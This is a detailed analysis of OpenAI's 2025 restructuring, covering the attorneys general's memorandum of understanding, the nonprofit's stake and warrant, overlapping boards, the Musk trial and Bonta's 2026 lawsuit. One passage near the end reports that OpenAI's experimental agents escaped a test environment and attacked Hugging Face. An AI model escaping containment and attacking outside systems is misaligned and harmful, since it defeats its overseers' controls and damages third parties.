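Tyler Whitmer, a former litigation partner who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, made the most detailed criticism of the May plan. On 12 May, he and four others signed a letter to Bonta and Jennings in which Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that the word "control" covered two very different arrangements.

Under the existing structure, the nonprofit owned the company that managed the for-profit, so the nonprofit could give the for-profit orders directly, and the operating agreement put the mission before profit. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would run the business. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, Whitmer gave the example of an unsafe model about to go on sale. The nonprofit could stop the release itself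 under the old structure, but under the new one it could only hope the directors it had chosen would do so.

Replacing the directors would not necessarily help, because their successors would have the same duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The attorneys general would also lose influence, since their authority over the business extends only as far as the nonprofit's powers.

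In its introduction to the interview, 80,000 Hours called OpenAI's concession "largely meaningless", but Whitmer said the plan could still turn out well if OpenAI wrote the right terms into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. When OpenAI's lawyers confirmed two days later that the nonprofit could remove directors at any time, Whitmer welcomed this but told Obsolete it was "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had.

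Whitmer was right that voting power alone does not change a director's duties. The interview probably overstates the danger that investors would sue directors who put safety first, since Delaware law gives informed and disinterested PBC directors wide discretion over how they balance competing interests. But the same discretion would protect directors who put profit first. The 12 May letter therefore asked for a certificate that made the mission the directors' primary duty, and for either stronger powers for the nonprofit or some other way of enforcing that duty.

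### Public Citizen and the $100 billion stake

On 11 September OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth $100 billion. The next day, in Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Weissman asked both attorneys general to reject the plan entirely or, failing that, to send the money to new, independent charities.

Weissman thought a large stake could make matters worse. The nonprofit would control the company and probably be its largest shareholder, so the company would answer to almost nobody else. If the company ran the nonprofit in practice, as he believed, the company's managers would escape both charitable supervision and ordinary shareholder pressure. A nonprofit with $100 billion to give away might also spend it in ways that helped the business.

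Some of Weissman's new evidence was weak. He treated the appointment of Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior BlackRock executive, as a sign that the nonprofit's board cared mainly about profit, but a charity that owns a huge company has reason to want a director who understands finance. OpenAI's change of position on regulation was stronger evidence. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that regulation of AI was essential, but by March 2025 the company was asking the federal government to override state AI laws. Weissman also quoted a letter that Bonta and Jennings had sent OpenAI a week earlier, after a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that OpenAI and its industry were "not where they need to be" on safety.

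Weissman argued that OpenAI should pay at least the difference between its $500 billion valuation and what it would be worth if the caps stayed, in exchange for removing them. This measures the right thing, but nobody can observe what the company would be worth with the caps, and anyone estimating it would have to guess how much of OpenAI's growth depended on money that investors would not have supplied under them.

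### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is six pages long and dated 27 October 2025. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed it for Bonta. Renny Hwang, a lawyer employed by one of the for-profit subsidiaries, signed for the nonprofit.

The company's certificate of incorporation must require its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding "safety and security issues". For example, they cannot weigh lost revenue when deciding whether to hold back a new model that looks dangerous. They may balance interests as other PBC directors do when deciding on prices, acquisitions or a stock market listing. Whitmer and his co-signers had asked for the mission to come first in every decision, but they got this only for safety and security. The MOU does not define "safety and security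 issues", except to include everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee decides.

The safety committee stays with the nonprofit and can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A separate contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. These powers largely address Whitmer's example of the unsafe model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The committee's exact authority depends on a board resolution from September 2024, which OpenAI had not made public when Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* appeared in November 2025.

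The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, through special shares called Class N. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate also lets shareholders dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit must approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of the company, and most new shares that carry a vote for directors.

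Within a year of the restructuring, at least one current director besides Kolter had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI could meet this term without recruiting anyone, by taking a director off the company's board. It had not named the second director when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed its progress in September 2026.

The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move out of California. An incomplete notice does not count, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. These terms do not give him a veto, but three weeks would be enough time to ask a court for an injunction. Senior people from the company must also be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must report publicly each year on its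 progress towards the mission.

Bonta's California Department of Justice presented the MOU's headquarters term as a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California". The term is looser than that, because it makes keeping both headquarters in the state subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and both boards' duties under Delaware law. Directors who decided that the mission required a move could therefore argue that the MOU allowed one, as long as they gave notice.

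The MOU contains no valuation of the nonprofit's stake. It also does not restore the old commitment that the nonprofit would govern AGI once OpenAI had built it. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, under a revised agreement with OpenAI announced alongside the restructuring, kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first.

The result was modest compared with the petition's demands. Bonta did not move the charitable assets to independent charities or publish an accounting of them. But a lawsuit would have been risky. OpenAI disputed that a charitable trust existed, and it was unclear whether Delaware or California law applied. Even a victory might only have preserved the 2019 structure, which the petitioners themselves thought had failed. By negotiating, Bonta got regular access to the company's managers and a rule on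 safety decisions that Delaware law does not impose on PBCs.

### Who can enforce the agreement

Only the Attorney General and the nonprofit signed the MOU, and either can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Because the company is not a party, Bonta would normally have to act against the nonprofit and rely on the nonprofit's control of the company. Terms that also appear in the company's certificate bind it directly under Delaware law. The MOU gives consumer groups no right to sue, so the EyesOnOpenAI coalition later had to ask Bonta to revisit it, a request the Economic Security Project announced.

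The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing, so a future Attorney General could agree to release OpenAI. The nonprofit's powers to appoint directors and approve major changes last only while it holds the Class N shares, which its board may give up. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control and require notice.

A court would probably treat OpenAI's commitments in the MOU as binding, because the words "It is therefore agreed" introduce them and most are phrased as things OpenAI "will" do. But the MOU calls them "representations", a word lawyers often use for statements of fact rather than promises about the future, which leaves some room to argue otherwise. The MOU sets no fines or other consequences for breaking a term.

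In return, the Attorney General agreed not to object to the restructuring, but he did not declare it lawful. No court examined the deal, and the MOU contains no findings on the 2019 transfer, the rewritten mission or the events of November 2023. His promise held only if OpenAI's statements to him, including its assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, were accurate and omitted no material fact. He also expressly reserved all his rights.

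Jennings issued her own Statement of No Objection on 28 October, after a review she had begun on 9 October 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice lists many of the same commitments, including the safety rule, the committee's power to halt releases and the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, but does not mention headquarters in California. Her office had hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal, though her announcement gave no figure for the nonprofit's stake. According to Not For Private Gain, Jennings later said her office would go to court if the public interest required it.

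## Whether the agreement secured fair value, independence and oversight

The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025, the day after the date on the MOU. In exchange for its old interests, the nonprofit received 26 percent of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that has run OpenAI's business since then. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts that stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

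### The price of the stake

The nonprofit received more in dollars than the minimum set by either Public Citizen or the coalition. But OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled since Public Citizen made its estimate, so comparing percentage stakes is fairer. Not For Private Gain provides a third comparison, a stake of about $30 billion that the press reported in January 2025 OpenAI was considering for the nonprofit. That came to between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used.

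| Yardstick | Share of the company's price at the time | Same share of $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stake reportedly under discussion in January 2025 ($30 billion) | 9 to 19 percent | $44 billion to $96 billion |
| Public Citizen's baseline ($30 billion) | 20 percent | $100 billion |
| Stake received in October 2025 ($130 billion) | 26 percent | $130 billion |
| Bid by Musk's group, the coalition's minimum ($97.4 billion) | 32 percent | $162 billion |

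The nonprofit therefore did better than Public Citizen's baseline and worse than Musk's bid, though neither comparison is exact. Both figures were based on the nonprofit losing all control, but it kept some through its power to appoint directors and its safety committee, which is a reason to accept less. However, Public Citizen's baseline left out the profits above the investors' caps, and the nonprofit gave up all of those.

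Those profits are the hardest part to value. According to press reports from 2023, the nonprofit owned about 2 percent of the old company's equity, which would be worth $10 billion at the new valuation. On that rough basis, it received another $120 billion for the profits above the caps and the control it surrendered. A 6 percent chance of $2 trillion in such profits would be worth $120 billion, ignoring the long wait and the value of control. A 20 percent chance would be worth $400 billion.

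Weissman had proposed a different test, that OpenAI should pay at least what removing the caps added to its value. By that test, $120 billion is enough only if the company would have been worth at least $380 billion with the caps in place.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the nonprofit gets more shares the further the price rises above that level. A tenfold rise over 15 years means growth of about 16.6 percent a year. It would make the company worth $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI sells new shares in the meantime, because new shares add to the company's value without raising the price of each share.

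The warrant replaces part of what the nonprofit lost, since it pays if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, which is also when profits would have passed the caps. But when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal in November 2025, OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the full details of the old caps. The group thought the stake and the warrant together were unlikely to match what the nonprofit had before. It also worried that the warrant's 15-year limit would tempt the nonprofit to favor speed when its safety committee decided whether to release a model. The old right to profits above the caps created a similar temptation, though without a deadline.

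The coalition's main complaint about the price is that no independent appraiser established that the nonprofit received fair value. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) made this complaint in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, and wrote that a court or another regulator could still order OpenAI to transfer more shares. Both are members of EyesOnOpenAI, and Catherine Bracy runs TechEquity, a nonprofit that works on the tech industry's economic effects.

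OpenAI responds that independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. This doesn't answer Weissman's 2024 objection that the seller had a conflict of interest, because Altman was one of the directors who approved the deal.

The bank Moelis & Company analyzed the deal for Delaware, so Aguilar and Bracy go too far if they mean that no outsider examined it. But neither Delaware's announcement nor the MOU gave a value for the stake, so the public cannot check the reasoning behind the 26 percent figure.

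The stake has since grown in value. By May 2026 the coalition said the nonprofit's assets were worth at least $180 billion (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). OpenAI has filed its first papers to list on the stock market, and Aguilar and Bracy said the listing could value it at up to $1 trillion. At that price 26 percent would be worth $260 billion, before any dilution. The increase shows the advantage of taking payment in shares, but it doesn't show that 26 percent was the right amount. Each additional percentage point the nonprofit didn't get in 2025 was worth $5 billion then and would be worth $10 billion at a $1 trillion valuation.

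Little of this value has reached the public so far. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the nonprofit announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 organizations in December 2025, about 0.03 percent of the value of its stake. Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation called the sum "embarrassingly small". Most large American foundations must pay out 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be $6.5 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. The rule does not apply to it because it is legally a public charity.

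The nonprofit has pledged $25 billion for health and for protecting society against risks from AI, but OpenAI would not tell the Chronicle when it would spend the money. A slow start is understandable because shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly, but a stock market listing would largely remove that reason for delay.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

Eight people sat on the nonprofit's board when the deal closed, and all except Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". In July 2026 two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. On 9 September Paul Christiano joined only the nonprofit's board, so nine of its eleven directors then sat on both.

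Because of the overlap, the same people now owe one duty to the nonprofit's mission and another to the company, where they must usually weigh shareholders' interests too. The nonprofit's strongest general power is to appoint and dismiss the company's directors, so the directors are mostly supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain concluded that if they are loyal mainly to the company, that power becomes "effectively meaningless".

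The attorneys general tried to reduce the problem without separating the boards. Directors who sit on both must attend yearly training on their duties. A majority of the company's directors must be independent of management, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

Christiano was a strong choice by the critics' standard, since Not For Private Gain had asked for a new nonprofit director with expertise in safety. The OpenAI Foundation says he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. He joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model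 evaluations.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, found that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" on nonprofit control but not the intent. EyesOnOpenAI appears to be the publisher, since the writers refer to the coalition's May 2026 letter as their own. They are not neutral, and they say it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission first under this structure. They are also a little unfair in describing Christiano's appointment as last-minute, since the deadline was about seven weeks away. But their count of the directors is correct, and one more independent member out of eleven does little to change who has the majority.

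Not For Private Gain, by contrast, called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal of December 2024, but still considered the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission. The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the groups used different benchmarks.

The coalition's benchmark is the health foundations that California created in the 1990s, whose boards were separate from the companies that had funded them. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's nonprofit and company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". Taylor, who chairs both boards, has defended the tie by arguing that the nonprofit will have more to give away as the company succeeds. That is a good argument for holding shares, but it doesn't explain why the same people should sit on both boards.

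Some observers compared OpenAI's nonprofit to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that controls a large drug business. Critics replied that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board. If they are right, OpenAI's nonprofit could also control its company without sharing directors with it.

Aguilar and Bracy point out that the nonprofit could sell its ordinary shares and keep its power to appoint directors, because that power comes from the separate Class N stock. This matters to the coalition, which wants the nonprofit to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. But selling would weaken the nonprofit's control in one way, because the other shareholders can dismiss some of the company's directors by a two-thirds vote. If votes follow shareholdings and the nonprofit votes its 26 percent against a dismissal, about nine-tenths of the other 74 percent would have to support it,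 which would be impossible without Microsoft. If the nonprofit sold all its ordinary shares, the support of two-thirds of the shares would be enough.

Evidence from Musk's lawsuit has raised a more specific concern about the directors' own investments. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the MOU, while Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. OpenAI classifies D'Angelo as independent. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Altman's stake in Helion, the fusion company Weissman had mentioned in 2024, was by then worth about $1.7 billion, and OpenAI was in talks to buy its electricity.

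These holdings establish conflicts of interest and give Bonta a reason to examine how the company's board judges independence. They don't show that OpenAI overpaid, which depends on the prices and on whether the directors concerned took part in the decisions.

### Requests to reopen the agreement

Bonta promised in October 2025 to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. The same day, Weissman called the new structure "impermissible" in a statement cited by Not For Private Gain. Not For Private Gain expected the attorneys general to have narrower authority than before, because the nonprofit now controlled less of the business. But it thought they might supervise OpenAI more in practice, since the agreements committed the company to public reports and regular meetings. Company executives meet with the attorneys general quarterly, and a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to them twice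 a year.

On 6 May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, the Economic Security Project announced that the EyesOnOpenAI coalition had asked Bonta to revisit the deal. The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any stock market listing, and a review of whether the nonprofit's governance and its compliance with the MOU protected those assets from conflicts of interest. It said the trial had shown that OpenAI's leaders judged the company's structure by what they stood to gain. It also cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives as grounds for asking whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board.

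Aguilar added that OpenAI seemed to have withheld important facts from Bonta during the negotiations. This could be the coalition's most legally important allegation, because Bonta's promise not to object held only if OpenAI's statements to him were accurate and complete. The coalition would need to identify a particular false or misleading statement, since evidence of selfish motives alone would not be enough.

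In response to a public records request, Bonta's office later confirmed to the coalition that it was investigating OpenAI. Aguilar and Bracy reported this in July but did not say what the investigation was about. By then the coalition had also written to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal stock market regulator, because it wanted OpenAI to fully disclose the risks of its structure before selling shares to the public.

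Relations between OpenAI and its critics had grown worse. During the Musk litigation, OpenAI had subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, to look for links to Musk. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that some of them saw this as intimidation. Yet OpenAI's nonprofit also gave $450,000 to PICO California, a coalition member, without special limits on the group's advocacy. PICO said it would remain in the coalition.

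### What the Musk trial decided

The trial could have produced the first court ruling on whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the founding mission and enriching themselves. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had donated without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the verdict was unanimous but advisory, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

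The time limit was three years, and Musk had filed in 2024. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that he dated the breach to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, while OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit in 2019. The jury agreed with OpenAI on the first question of the verdict form and went no further. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called this a substantive decision. The jury did decide that Musk had sued too late, but as his lawyer Steven Molo said, there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". The jury also did not decide whether the Attorney General could still bring his own case.

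While the jury deliberated, Gonzalez Rogers began hearing evidence on remedies, but the trial ended soon afterward. An expert for Musk had testified for about an hour, attributing $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. A victory for Musk could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, more than its entire stake was worth in October 2025. That the money would have gone to the nonprofit weakens the objection Bonta's office had raised a year earlier, that Musk seemed to want the charitable assets for himself. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk announced an appeal, and Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested it would be hard to win.

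### Bonta's lawsuit of November 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation, and his office served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which depends on the MOU or on charitable trust law.

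The suit nevertheless bears on how well the agreement is working. The MOU gave the nonprofit's safety committee authority over how OpenAI both develops and releases models. Bonta now alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight, and that it had a culture of putting growth ahead of safety. If he proves this, the committee either did not know enough about the tests, lacked authority over them, or failed to stop them. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that part-time directors could not supervise a company of thousands without full-time staff.

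The *OpenAI Report Card* offers weaker evidence on the same point. It criticizes OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring, but OpenAI disbanded one of them, the long-term safety team, in 2024, before the restructuring. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

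Bonta also seems to have less access to information than the MOU suggested he would. Its regular meetings were supposed to keep his office informed about OpenAI's operations, but he complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If his account is accurate, he still needed subpoenas, and now a lawsuit, despite the meetings.

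Bonta is suing the nonprofit as well as the company, and wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Anything the nonprofit paid would come out of the charitable assets that his office is responsible for protecting. The sum would probably be small compared with the nonprofit's stake, since it would take 400,000 violations to reach $1 billion.
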